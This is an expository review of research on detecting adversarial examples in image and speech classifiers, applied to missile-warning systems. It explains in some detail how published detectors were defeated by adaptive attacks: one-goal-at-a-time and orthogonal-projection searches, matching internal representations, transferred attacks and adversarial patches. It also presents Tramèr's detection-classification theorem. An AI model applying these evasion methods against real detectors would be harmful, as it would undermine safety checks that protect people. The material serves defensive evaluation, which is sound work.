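Carlini and Wagner traced the MNIST result to the images' blank borders. The dataset's creators placed each digit in the middle of a larger grid, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last patterns consist mostly of these pixels, and the last 74 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training data. Typical attacks slightly change every part of the image, including the border. Dividing such a change by a spread of almost zero gives an enormous score, which probably explains the 10 billion standard deviations.

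The detector had therefore relied on a quirk of the dataset, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner did the equivalent by restricting their attack to the first patterns. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, they found no detectable difference between ordinary images and their adversarial ones. In the slides for a talk on the paper, they concluded that researchers should separate the artefacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

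Missile warning could have a similar problem, because training simulations might hold constant some value that varies slightly in real sensor data. A detector that relied on this value could do very well on simulated data and then fail on real data.

Two more schemes used principal components. Bhagoji and colleagues kept only the first components and trained the classifier on those, which should make it ignore changes to the others. This is closer to strengthening the classifier than to detecting attacks. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions that kept between 9 and 784 components. The best kept 25, and attacking it took nearly three times as much distortion as attacking the version that kept all 784. But Bhagoji's network was a simple type that is easy to attack, and almost any standard image classifier with no defence was both more accurate and harder to fool. Adding the same step to a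 standard classifier gave no benefit.

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied the analysis to the classifier's internal layers. They put a simple detector on each layer and rejected an image if any detector in the chain flagged it. They reported catching more than 85% of attacks. This design works only if each detector rejects almost no ordinary images, because the false positives add up. If five detectors each rejected 37% of ordinary images independently, together they would reject about 90%. Against the attack in the original paper, the first detector caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack on MNIST, it caught 62% with a false-positive rate of 37%, and the whole chain rejected 92% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the chain rejected 98% of ordinary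 images.

### Comparing inputs with ordinary data

A third approach compared suspicious images with ordinary ones using established statistical methods. Besides the extra label, Grosse and colleagues tried maximum mean discrepancy, a test that estimates whether two batches of images come from the same distribution. About 50 attacked images were usually enough to detect a difference, though some attacks needed 100 and the test couldn't detect one kind of attack.

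Carlini and Wagner ran the test on 100 images made with their attack, and it did not distinguish them from normal images. On CIFAR-10, it failed even with 10,000 images, the whole test set. They considered it one of the most powerful tests of its kind and concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples unless the tests were changed significantly.

The test would have been a poor fit for missile warning even if it had worked. It applies to a whole batch of inputs, so a crew couldn't use it to find which input to look at, a limitation that Grosse and colleagues stressed. It also gets weaker when a batch mixes a few attacked inputs with many ordinary ones, as a batch would during a disguised launch.

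In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed a test for single images. They assumed that ordinary images form one cluster for each label in the classifier's last internal layer, and that an attacked image usually lands near the wrong cluster but not inside it. Their score, called kernel density, measures how close an image is in that layer to the training images with the same label, and a low score is suspicious.

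Carlini and Wagner found that the kernel-density test worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the attacked image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. Feinman and colleagues had found that attacks lowered the density of 92% of CIFAR-10 images. They had used a different network and a version of the attack that changes fewer pixels, so an attack's effect on density seems to depend on such details.

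To evade the test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for any image with lower density than the median training image. They first searched for an image that fooled the classifier, then adjusted it until its density was normal. The attack worked, but the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people begin to notice something is wrong with the digits.

### Randomness and blurring

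Feinman and colleagues also proposed the detector that held up best. It uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They left dropout on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the answers varied. An ordinary image should get nearly the same answer each time, while an adversarial image should get inconsistent answers because it may depend on fine details of the network.

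They combined this score with kernel density, partly because the two miss different attacks. When an attack on CIFAR-10 continued well past the classifier's first mistake, the answers became more variable for only 4% of images, but the density fell for nearly 99%. Across several kinds of attack that were not designed to evade it, the combined detector gave a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen unattacked one about 93% of the time on MNIST and 86% on CIFAR-10.

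Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout score on its own. It caught 75% of attacks that ignored the detector on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Their first adaptive attack joined the classifier and the detector into one function, as they had done with Gong's network, but it failed here because the detector caught 60% of the attacked images. Had they stopped there, they could have reported that the detector survived an adaptive attack.

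They found that penalizing the dropout score didn't work because the score uses the network's final probabilities, which vary over such a wide range that no value of c works well. Instead, they fixed the random choices in several different ways, which gave them several ordinary networks, and searched for an image that all of these networks would give the same chosen wrong label. If enough versions of the network agree, the answers hardly vary, so the detector doesn't flag the image.

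The new attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector 98% of the time. The average distortion was 3.68 on MNIST, close to the point where people notice it. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.1, about five times the usual figure but still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence of the ten they had not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work. However, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, points out that the defence requires a network designed with dropout, which newer methods were already replacing.

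Li and Li also proposed blurring each image slightly before classifying it, by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. Blurring corrected the label for 80% of attacks that were designed without knowledge of the defense and had only just fooled the classifier. But averaging is a fixed calculation, so an attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network. When Carlini and Wagner did so, the attack needed no more distortion than it had without the blurring.

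### Attackers without the parameters

All the adaptive attacks so far used the detector's exact parameters, which an adversary might not have. To see how much that mattered, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained one protected model on each half. They developed attacks on one model, which served as the attacker's copy, and tried them on the other, which served as the defender's.

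Without a detector, 98% of the transferred attacks worked, with an average distortion of 5.1. With Grosse's extra label on both models, 98% still worked, and the average distortion rose only 4%, to 5.3. Keeping the parameters secret therefore hindered the attacker much more than the detector did, since it raised the distortion from about 2 to about 5.

Against Metzen's detector, 84% of attacks transferred when the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Allowing 28% more distortion raised the transfer rate to 98%. Against the kernel density detector, the attacker needed only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, and succeeded with no additional distortion. Against the dropout detector, 90% of attacks transferred, and 98% transferred when the distortion rose to 4.23.

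These attackers still had the advantage of knowing the detector's design and having training data from the same source as the defender's. A state attacking another country's warning classifier might have infrared records from its own satellites, but those would come from different sensors, and none of these tests shows how well an attack would transfer under those conditions. The tests do show that keeping a detector's parameters secret doesn't protect it if the attacker can build a close copy.

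### How much harder did the detectors make the attacks?

The table shows how much more distortion, on average, an attacker with full knowledge needed to defeat five of the detectors than to fool an unprotected classifier.

| Detector | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Grosse) | 10% | under 5% |
| Separate network (Gong) | 13% | under 5% |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | not claimed | 34% |
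| Kernel density (Feinman) | 86% | failed against unaware attackers |
| Dropout (Feinman) | 80% | about 400% |

The results for kernel density and dropout are a real achievement on MNIST. An attacker who must nearly double the distortion can succeed on fewer images within a fixed distortion limit, and may have to make visible changes. In a physical attack on a sensor, a larger change could also be more expensive or harder to carry out. But kernel density, the most effective detector on MNIST, was useless on the more complex images, which are probably a better guide to real sensor data, though still a poor one.

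People could see the changes, but this also offers less protection than it seems to, because a warning crew would probably look less carefully at inputs the detector didn't flag. An analyst might never examine an altered input that would have looked strange to them.

### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner ended with recommendations for anyone proposing a new detector, and noted that most of the papers they examined had followed none of them. The first is to test against the strongest known attacks, since six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. Metzen's detection rate of 99% on weak attacks gave little indication of how the detector would do against a better one.

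They also ask researchers to show that adaptive attacks fail, by building a penalty that covers both the classifier and the detector and minimising it with a strong search. This is hard to show because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose a bad penalty. Hendrycks and Gimpel could not evade their own detector, and the first adaptive attack on the dropout detector mostly failed, but better attacks defeated both detectors. A warning detector's builders are therefore not the best people to certify it, especially if they stop at the first attack that fails.

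Another rule is to report the false-positive rate along with the detection rate, and at minimum to give the detection rate when 1% of ordinary inputs are flagged. That allows fair comparisons between detectors, but 1% would be far too many flags for missile warning, so operators would need to know the detection rate at a much lower false-positive rate. Only some of the results above, all against weaker attacks, provide this. For example, the first stage of Li and Li's chain caught 80% of adversarial inputs with no false positives.

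Researchers should also test on more than MNIST, where the images' blank borders made a weak detector look almost perfect. For missile warning, that would mean testing on recordings from the actual sensors as well as on simulations.

The last recommendation is to release the source code. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten schemes, even by asking, and had to rebuild those schemes before attacking them. A government is unlikely to publish the code of a warning classifier, but it could get part of the benefit by secretly giving a separate team of attackers full access to the classifier and the detector, with enough time to try more than one penalty.

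## Have later detectors survived attackers who know about them?

Few later detectors have survived attackers who know about them. After 2017, researchers who built detectors increasingly attacked them before publishing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) put the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But other people who attacked the same detectors usually found a way past them that the inventors had missed, so a detector's record depends heavily on who tested it.

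### Combining weak detectors

One response to the failures of 2017 was to use several detectors at once. If three detectors each miss 20% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested this idea on three combinations. Like Carlini and Wagner, they gave the attacker full knowledge and measured how much distortion each attack needed.

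Feature squeezing, a detector by Xu and colleagues, simplifies an image in two ways. One rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The classifier runs on the original and both simplified versions, and the detector flags the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% accuracy on an even mix of ordinary images and attacks made without knowledge of the detector.

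He and colleagues searched for images that would get the same wrong label in every version, and succeeded with every image they tried. On MNIST digits, the average distortion was 1.38 with no defence, 3.86 with rounding alone and 4.76 with the full detector. On CIFAR-10 objects, it was 0.21 with no defence and 0.60 with the full detector, which is still too small to see. On average, the attacked CIFAR-10 images had lower suspicion scores than the originals.

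On CIFAR-10, the attack on rounding alone needed more distortion (0.95) than the attack on the full detector. Adding a second check should not make rounding much easier to fool, so the first attack probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. Distortion figures like these measure what one attack needed, and a better attack may need less.

The second combination used one classifier trained on all ten digits and twenty specialists, each trained on some of them. An attack had to make the general classifier and every relevant specialist misclassify the input with high confidence. This took only 6% more distortion than fooling a single classifier with similar confidence.

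For the third combination, He and colleagues joined three of the unrelated detectors from 2017: Gong's separate network, Metzen's network on the inner layers and Feinman's kernel density. The system flagged an image if any of the three did. The distortion an attack needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, and the changes remained invisible.

Part of the explanation is that the detectors often miss the same images. Of the images built only to evade Metzen's detector, 51% also got past Gong's and 92% got past Feinman's. An attacker can also search for images that all three detectors miss, whereas the 0.8% figure assumes that attacks land at random. He et al. did this by treating the highest of the three detectors' scores as the score of a single detector and running the usual search. The detectors' false positives add up, as they did in Li and Li's chain of detectors.

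This result doesn't count against dual phenomenology. The combined detectors all take the same image as input, so one set of changes could fool them all, whereas altering infrared data doesn't change the radar data.

### Why the inventors' own attacks failed

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. They chose the thirteen before attacking them and reported every result. Five of the defences flag suspicious inputs, and for each of these they looked for what the original tests had overlooked.

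Roth and colleagues built a detector on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. It adds random noise to an image and measures how far the classifier's scores shift. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because some move an image just across the boundary between two labels, where noise easily changes the answer. Others move it so far across that the classifier is abnormally confident, and noise sharply lowers that confidence.

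The inventors tried an adaptive attack, which produced images that could withstand noise. But it pushed the classifier's confidence as high as possible, so the detector caught most of the images. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image with a different label and altered the attacked image until the classifier gave both nearly the same raw scores. The attacked image then had ordinary confidence as well as the wrong label. The inventors had claimed to detect 71% of attacked images at a perturbation budget of 8 brightness steps out of 256. The new attack cut that to 17%, and to zero once it also accounted for the noise.

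Hu and colleagues designed a detector to close this gap. It makes the same noise check, then runs its own attack on the incoming image and counts the steps needed to change the label. Ordinary images are easy to attack, so one that takes many steps is suspicious. To evade both checks, an image must keep its label under random noise but lose it quickly under a deliberate attack. Hu and colleagues tested the detector with an adaptive attack that pursued four goals at once but did almost nothing to balance them.

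Tramèr and colleagues noticed that two standard attacks, which usually perform about equally well, had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time in Hu's tests. They traced the difference to Hu's code, which omitted a usual step of the attack. Their own attack made an image that the classifier confidently mislabelled, then moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

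Four of the five used images. The fifth protected speech recognition, and its input is the most like a missile track because it is a signal that unfolds over time. The detector transcribes the first part of a recording and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. A warning detector could do something similar with the first seconds of a track. Yang and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks on the speech detector, some of which failed even with no limit on distortion. An attacker who can change a recording without limit should always succeed eventually, so those failures should have raised suspicion. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in the attack code but could not confirm it. Their version of nearly the same attack succeeded every time, and raised the typical distortion only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

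Li and colleagues combined three networks, four scoring terms and a lot of randomness with a detector that rejects unusual label probabilities. Standard attacks had little success against this defense. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms mattered much. When they attacked that term and ignored the detector, the detector caught only 10% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 20% on MNIST. They then altered CIFAR-10 images so that the network represented them internally like an ordinary image from another class, and this attack always worked.

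This matching trick threatens many detectors, because if an altered input produces the same internal calculations as an ordinary one, any statistic computed from them will look ordinary too. Tramèr and colleagues note that such matching is much harder against a classifier trained on adversarial examples to resist them.

Yin and colleagues used that kind of training, and theirs is the only one of the five detectors that kept some of its protection. They trained a separate detector for each label to reject altered images of everything else. Tramèr and colleagues thought Yin's team had done everything right and at first expected the defence to survive. But Yin's team had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong-label detectors together, when an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the label the classifier gives. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one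 label at a time, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another, at a false-positive rate of 5%. More computing time barely improved the attack, so the remaining 37% may be real. Ordinary training on adversarial examples still achieves higher accuracy under attack without any detector.

The inventors of these detectors made different mistakes, so no checklist would have caught them all. Tramèr and colleagues warn that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. They also say that the automated attack tools of the time could not be applied directly to detectors. A military buyer therefore couldn't rely on a standard set of attacks to certify a warning detector, and would need people to study its design.

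### How attacks with two goals waste their budget

Researchers had usually attacked detectors by minimizing a weighted sum of two penalties, one for a correct label and one for being flagged. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often fails. The attacker can change the input only by a limited amount. If the weight favours evading the detector, the search uses up that amount lowering a suspicion score that is already low enough, while the classifier still gives the right label. If it favours fooling the classifier, the search makes the wrong label ever more certain while the detector still flags the image. The best weight can also change during a single search, so there may be no fixed value that works.

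Their simpler remedy is to pursue one goal at each step, so that the attack never uses any of its budget on a goal it has already met. If the classifier doesn't yet give the wrong label the attacker wants, the step targets only the classifier. Otherwise, it targets only the detector.

This can still go wrong when the two goals conflict, because each step towards one may undo the last step towards the other. The second remedy removes the conflicting part of each step. Let a be the direction that best fools the classifier and b the direction that best lowers the suspicion score. The attack moves along

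a − [(a · b) / (b · b)] b,

which is at right angles to b. Suppose the best step for the classifier is 3 units right and 4 up, while the detector's score falls fastest straight down. The formula removes the upward part and leaves 3 units right. That step makes less progress against the classifier, but as long as it is small it hardly changes the detector's score.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both versions on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot detector plants weaknesses in the classifier so that attacks will find them and leave a recognisable trace. Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal calculations. The sensitivity detector compares the classifier's output with that of another classifier run on a transformed version of the image, and flags disagreement. The fourth detector uses methods from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages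 in images, to look for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels.

The table gives the share of attacks that produced the wrong label the attacker chose without being flagged, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The two budgets are about 2.5 and 8 brightness steps out of 256.

| Detector | Inventors' tests | Better new attack, smaller budget | Better new attack, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
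| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% |

With the larger budget, all four classifiers fell to 0% accuracy while the detectors caught none of the attacks. Even when the detectors were strict enough to flag half of all ordinary images, they missed between 62% and 98% of attacks.

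Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the steganalysis detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network, so they didn't attack the exact system its inventors had published. Their result still shows that the pixel relations are a poor basis for detection. For the other three detectors, they used the inventors' own models, and the inventors of two confirmed that the attacks worked. Neither the one-goal-at-a-time attack nor the right-angle version was always better. Against dense-layer analysis with the smaller budget, the first succeeded 83% of the time and the second 37%.

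Altogether, these two teams attacked nine detectors and defeated eight of them almost completely. That probably overstates how vulnerable detectors are in general, since researchers have less reason to publish an attack that fails. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the original 2017 study and the studies by He, Tramèr and Bryniarski, so much of the record comes from one researcher and his collaborators. But twelve of the thirteen groups whose defences Tramèr and colleagues attacked confirmed the results, and a separate team broke Roth's detector with a very similar attack.

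### Patches, queries and replacement classifiers

Later research has moved towards attacks that someone might carry out in practice, such as adversarial patches. These are printed patterns that an attacker puts in a scene, and they can completely change the small area they cover. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences against patches that hide people from models trained to find them. They used 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 visible-light images. Most of the defences locate the patch and remove it so that the model can try again, rather than referring the image to a human.

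Against patches designed only to fool the person-finding models, the three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised the models' average precision (a score out of 100 for finding people) from about 31 with no defence to about 76. Zheng and colleagues then designed patches with full knowledge of each defence and found that these could substantially bypass most of the defences. For example, smoother patches got past a defence that looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels.

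Four defences held up better, for two different reasons. PAD relies on a large, complex model and DIFFender on a random process, and both make it hard for an attacker to calculate which changes would help. Earlier research gives reason to doubt this kind of resistance. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at one conference in 2018 had seemed strong because of a similar obstacle, and that attackers got round all seven. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, a long time in a warning chain, and in physical tests it sometimes mistook people for patches.

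The other two, Zmask and Jedi, look for properties that patches seem to need to work, such as an unusually strong response inside the model. An attacker can suppress these properties, but doing so makes the patch much less effective, which is a more convincing reason to expect a defence to last. However, both were mediocre even against patches not designed to evade them. Zmask raised the average score only to 57 and Jedi to 59, and against the worst combination of patch and model they scored 6 and 19.

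Training on a wider range of patches also helped. A defence called SAC had scored 4 against a kind of patch printed on clothing. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their collection, which didn't include that kind, it scored 71. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18 to 22 against the same patch. Developers of a warning detector could similarly train it on simulated deceptions, though they would have to guess what an adversary might try.

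Stateful detection looks for signs that an attack is being prepared, rather than for the attack itself. An attacker who can't see inside a model may send it many slightly different inputs and use the outputs to design an attack. A stateful detector compares each new input with earlier ones and raises an alarm when it finds too many close variations. Its weakness is that harmless inputs can also be similar, such as successive frames from a security camera, and these can cause false alarms.

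Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, first broke Blacklight, an older detector of this type that saves time by comparing short codes computed from pieces of each image. They broke it with inputs that were nearly identical but had different codes. Their own detector keeps part of the comparison random and secret. It then checks whether the classifier's probabilities are related from one input to the next, as they should be when an attacker uses each answer to choose the next input. They report a detection rate of up to 100% with at most 6% false positives, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier methods, and say that their detector resists an adaptive attack developed to defeat such detectors. The inventors ran these tests themselves, as the inventors of earlier detectors did before other researchers broke them.

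Stateful detection has a narrow use in missile warning. It looks for similar inputs, but successive satellite images of the same region are naturally alike, and nobody outside should be able to send trial inputs to the classifier. A stateful detector could be used to monitor a test copy held by a contractor, or to look for an insider running experiments. It would not detect an attacker who practised on their own model.

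A detector that reads a classifier's internal calculations usually stops working when someone replaces the classifier. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the core of the old detector and train a small adapter that converts the new classifier's calculations into a form the core can use. They tested this on three collections of small images and three changes of classifier, with four attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together. Overall, the adapted detectors separated attacked images from ordinary ones better than detectors trained from scratch did.

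Warning systems will need replacements of this kind as satellites and software change. But the advantage was smallest when there was little data for the new classifier, as is likely after a new batch of satellites. Reusing the core could also help an attacker who had studied the old detector, since they would already know most of the new one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed the test themselves, so it shows that the method beats the alternatives they compared it with, but is weaker evidence of how it would fare against a determined outsider.

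### Attackers who cannot see the model

Much of this record may not apply to a real warning classifier, because the attacks that broke these detectors used the detectors' exact parameters. A real attacker would probably not have those parameters, could not submit trial inputs and see the labels, and might have to alter a physical scene rather than pixels. Under those conditions, a detector that fails against a fully informed attacker could still stop most attacks.

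Tests of transferred attacks give this reply some support. Tramèr and colleagues say that the best attacks developed on a copy typically succeed against the original less than half the time, and that two networks of the same design can differ greatly internally. Carlini and Wagner's much higher rates came from tests in which distortion had no fixed limit and both models were trained on data from the same source. An attacker who must keep the changes small, or whose data come from a different source, should do worse.

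How much this protects a country depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose each disguised missile independently has a 40% chance of getting past both the classifier and the detector. The chance that ten missiles all get past is about 0.01%. An attacker who wants to create one false missile has an easier task, since five attempts at the same odds would give a 92% chance of at least one success. Independence is doubtful in both cases, because ten missiles with the same disguise, for example, would probably succeed or fail together. Failed attempts may also produce flags that alert the crew.

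An attacker's inability to send trial inputs is a stronger barrier. Hiding a model's parameters achieves little if attackers can query it freely. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks using only the final labels can match those with full knowledge of the model if they run long enough, but Lee and colleagues say such attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. A state could query a working warning system only by staging events for its sensors. At 50 test launches a year, 10,000 queries would take 200 years, and the attacker would rarely learn the classifier's label.

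Test launches are more useful as training data. A state can record its own launches with its own satellites, and it knows which missile it fired. Its rivals' satellites record the same launches, and developers would presumably use those recordings to train a rival's warning classifier. The launching state could therefore train a copy of that classifier on many of the same events, recorded by different sensors. Lee and colleagues say the data used to train a copy must closely resemble the original training data, so the difference between sensors offers some protection.

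A data leak could remove that protection even if the parameters stayed secret. Carlini and Wagner needed only a small sample of similar data to beat the kernel-density detector. An attacker who stole a sample of satellite recordings might be able to build a good copy of the model, and the owners of the recordings might consider them less sensitive than the model. If the parameters leaked, the attacker would have the access that the independent tests assumed, and the operators might not know about the leak.

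Physical conditions also make attacks harder. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone, the patches worked but became less effective with distance. The detector's average precision for finding people rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. Missile-warning satellites observe launches from far above the atmosphere, and an attacker can't choose the brightness of each pixel. A finely tuned physical disguise therefore seems difficult, though a cruder change to how a launch looks might still work.

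These limits don't apply to an attacker who breaks into the data stream and changes the numbers directly. The break-in might also let them copy the classifier and the detector, or at least collect their inputs and outputs. A single breach could therefore defeat both secrecy and the physical limits, so the two are not independent protections. Limited access is a good argument only against an adversary who can manipulate what the sensor measures but can't get inside the network.

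He, Tramèr, Bryniarski, Zheng and their colleagues attacked detectors for photographs, digits and speech, not infrared tracks or radar returns. In a more relevant test, a team would attack a detector built for the defender's sensors, using only launch recordings that a rival state could collect for itself. The team could then repeat the attack with a stolen sample of the defender's recordings, and then with the full parameters, to show how much of the detector's protection depends on secrecy.

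## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

Attackers who knew about the detectors got past nearly all of them, although detection looks easier than correct classification. A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an input, while a classifier has to give the right label despite the change. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect these failures. He proved that anyone with a detector that works against changes of a certain size can use it to build a classifier that works against changes half that size. The classifier would be far too slow to run, but it would need no more training data than the detector.

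### Robust risk with detection

Tramèr treats the classifier and the detector as one system, f, which gives each input either a label or a flag. If x is a random ordinary input and y is its correct label, the system's robust risk with detection is the probability that

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor a flag for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

This is the share of inputs for which the system either errs on the clean version or accepts and mislabels some altered version within the perturbation budget ε. The remaining share is the system's robust accuracy with detection. As in Laidlaw and Feizi's error measures, flagging an ordinary input counts as an error and flagging an altered one counts as a success, however much of the crew's time the flag takes. A classifier with no detector has to meet a stricter standard, because it must label every altered version correctly.

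### From a detector to a classifier

The new classifier first runs the original system on its input, x′. If the system gives a label, the classifier returns that label. If the system flags x′, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system doesn't flag, and returns the label the system gives it. If there is no such input, the classifier picks a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose ε is 8 and the original system is robust on a certain launch, x. It labels x "attack", and it gives every altered version within 8 units either the label "attack" or a flag. An attacker now moves the launch by up to 4 units, to x′. If the system labels x′, the label must be "attack". If it flags x′, the search can't come up empty, because x itself has no flag and lies within 4 units of x′. The search may find some other unflagged input, x″, but

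d(x, x″) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, x″) ≤ 4 + 4 = 8.

So x″ is also within the original budget, by the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), and its label must be "attack" too. The new classifier therefore gives the right label to every version of the launch within 4 units.

The argument applies to each input separately, so it holds for rare inputs as well as common ones. If a detector protects 75% of launches at ε, the slow classifier protects at least 75% of launches at ε/2, even if only one input in a million is a launch. The classifier also does at least as well as the detector on ordinary inputs. It is impractical because it has to search for an unflagged input, and nobody has an efficient way to do that when the detector is a deep network.

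Error-correcting codes follow a similar rule. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets an invalid message and knows that something went wrong. Choosing the nearest valid message corrects one flipped bit but not two, because two flips turn 000 into something like 011, which is closer to 111. The code can therefore detect twice as many errors as it can correct. In Tramèr's construction, the ordinary input corresponds to the valid message and the attacker's change corresponds to the noise.

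### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector flags every input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. Suppose it accepted an altered input x′ with the wrong label. The classifier would then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x′, including the point halfway between x′ and the original input x. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust on x. This is the same method as Laidlaw and Feizi's buffer around the boundary between labels, with the width set to half the attacker's budget.

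The buffer also catches ordinary inputs, so the detector is only as accurate without an attack as the classifier is under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. A detector built from it could withstand changes of 16 steps on about 75% of images, but it would flag or mislabel the other 25% even without an attack. Since the classifier mislabels only 6.4% of ordinary images, the detector would flag at least 18% of them. At that rate, a warning crew would receive 180,000 flags for every million ordinary inputs.

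Both constructions reuse a trained model, so neither needs additional data. Known limits on robust classifiers therefore also apply to detectors, once the budget is doubled. For some tasks, for example, learning to withstand attacks provably takes more training data than learning to label ordinary inputs. Using a detector doesn't avoid that requirement, and developers of a warning classifier have very few real launches to train on.

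### What fourteen detectors implied

The theorem can be used to quickly check claims about detectors. In 2019, Miller and colleagues published results for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to 75% robust accuracy with detection at a distortion of 2.9. If those results are right, a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distortion of 1.45 must also exist. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 30% at 1.45. Either Miller's team had made a huge advance in robust classification without claiming it, or a better attack would lower the detector's robust accuracy.

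Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way. Where the inventors had not reported the robust risk, he estimated an upper limit by adding the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the error rate on ordinary inputs. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves a robust accuracy of 56%. (The sum counts some inputs twice, so the inventors' real claims may have been even stronger.)

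The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows four of these 12 and the two exceptions, by Roth and Jha. Some budgets limit the total distortion and others limit the change to each pixel.

| Detector | Images | Budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | distortion 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
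| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | distortion 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Li | CIFAR-10 | 26 steps | 80% | 44% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10 steps | 76% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet | 2 steps | 30% | 55% |

Raghuram and colleagues also reported 74% on MNIST digits at a distortion of 8.9, a plainly impossible result. That distortion is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often replace a 3 with an ordinary 8, and no detector could identify the change.

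Roth's claim looked plausible by this test, but better attacks still defeated the detector. The check can catch implausibly strong claims, but a claim that passes may still be false. It is also a little unfair to the many inventors who had tried only a fixed set of attacks, because Tramèr treated their results as claims about the worst case. He chose detectors partly because their results were easy to convert, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate for the whole field.

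The records for robust classification have improved since. The best CIFAR-10 result at 8 steps on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, was 65.87% in late 2020, and Bunzel reports 75.28% in July 2026. At a distortion of 0.5, the best result rose from 80.53% to 87.28%. On ImageNet, the record at 4 steps is now 62.12%. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so either progress has stalled or researchers have stopped submitting their models.

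Some of the old claims still imply better classifiers than any in these records. Li's claim implies 80% accuracy at 13 steps, but the record is 75% at 8 steps, which is an easier test. Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim implies 76% on ImageNet at 5 steps, and the record at 4 steps is 14 points lower. RobustBench has no ranking at a distortion of 1.45, so there is no equally good comparison for Miller's claim.

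### Does it matter that the classifier is slow?

The theorem's classifier would take too much computing time to run, so someone could accept the theorem, doubt that such a classifier is much of a breakthrough, and still believe a strong claim about a detector. Tramèr replies that it would be a breakthrough, because researchers did not know how to make classifiers more robust by giving them more computing time. Networks trained on adversarial examples can already classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack but fail on new images, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. He presents this as evidence and says he doesn't know whether more computing time would help.

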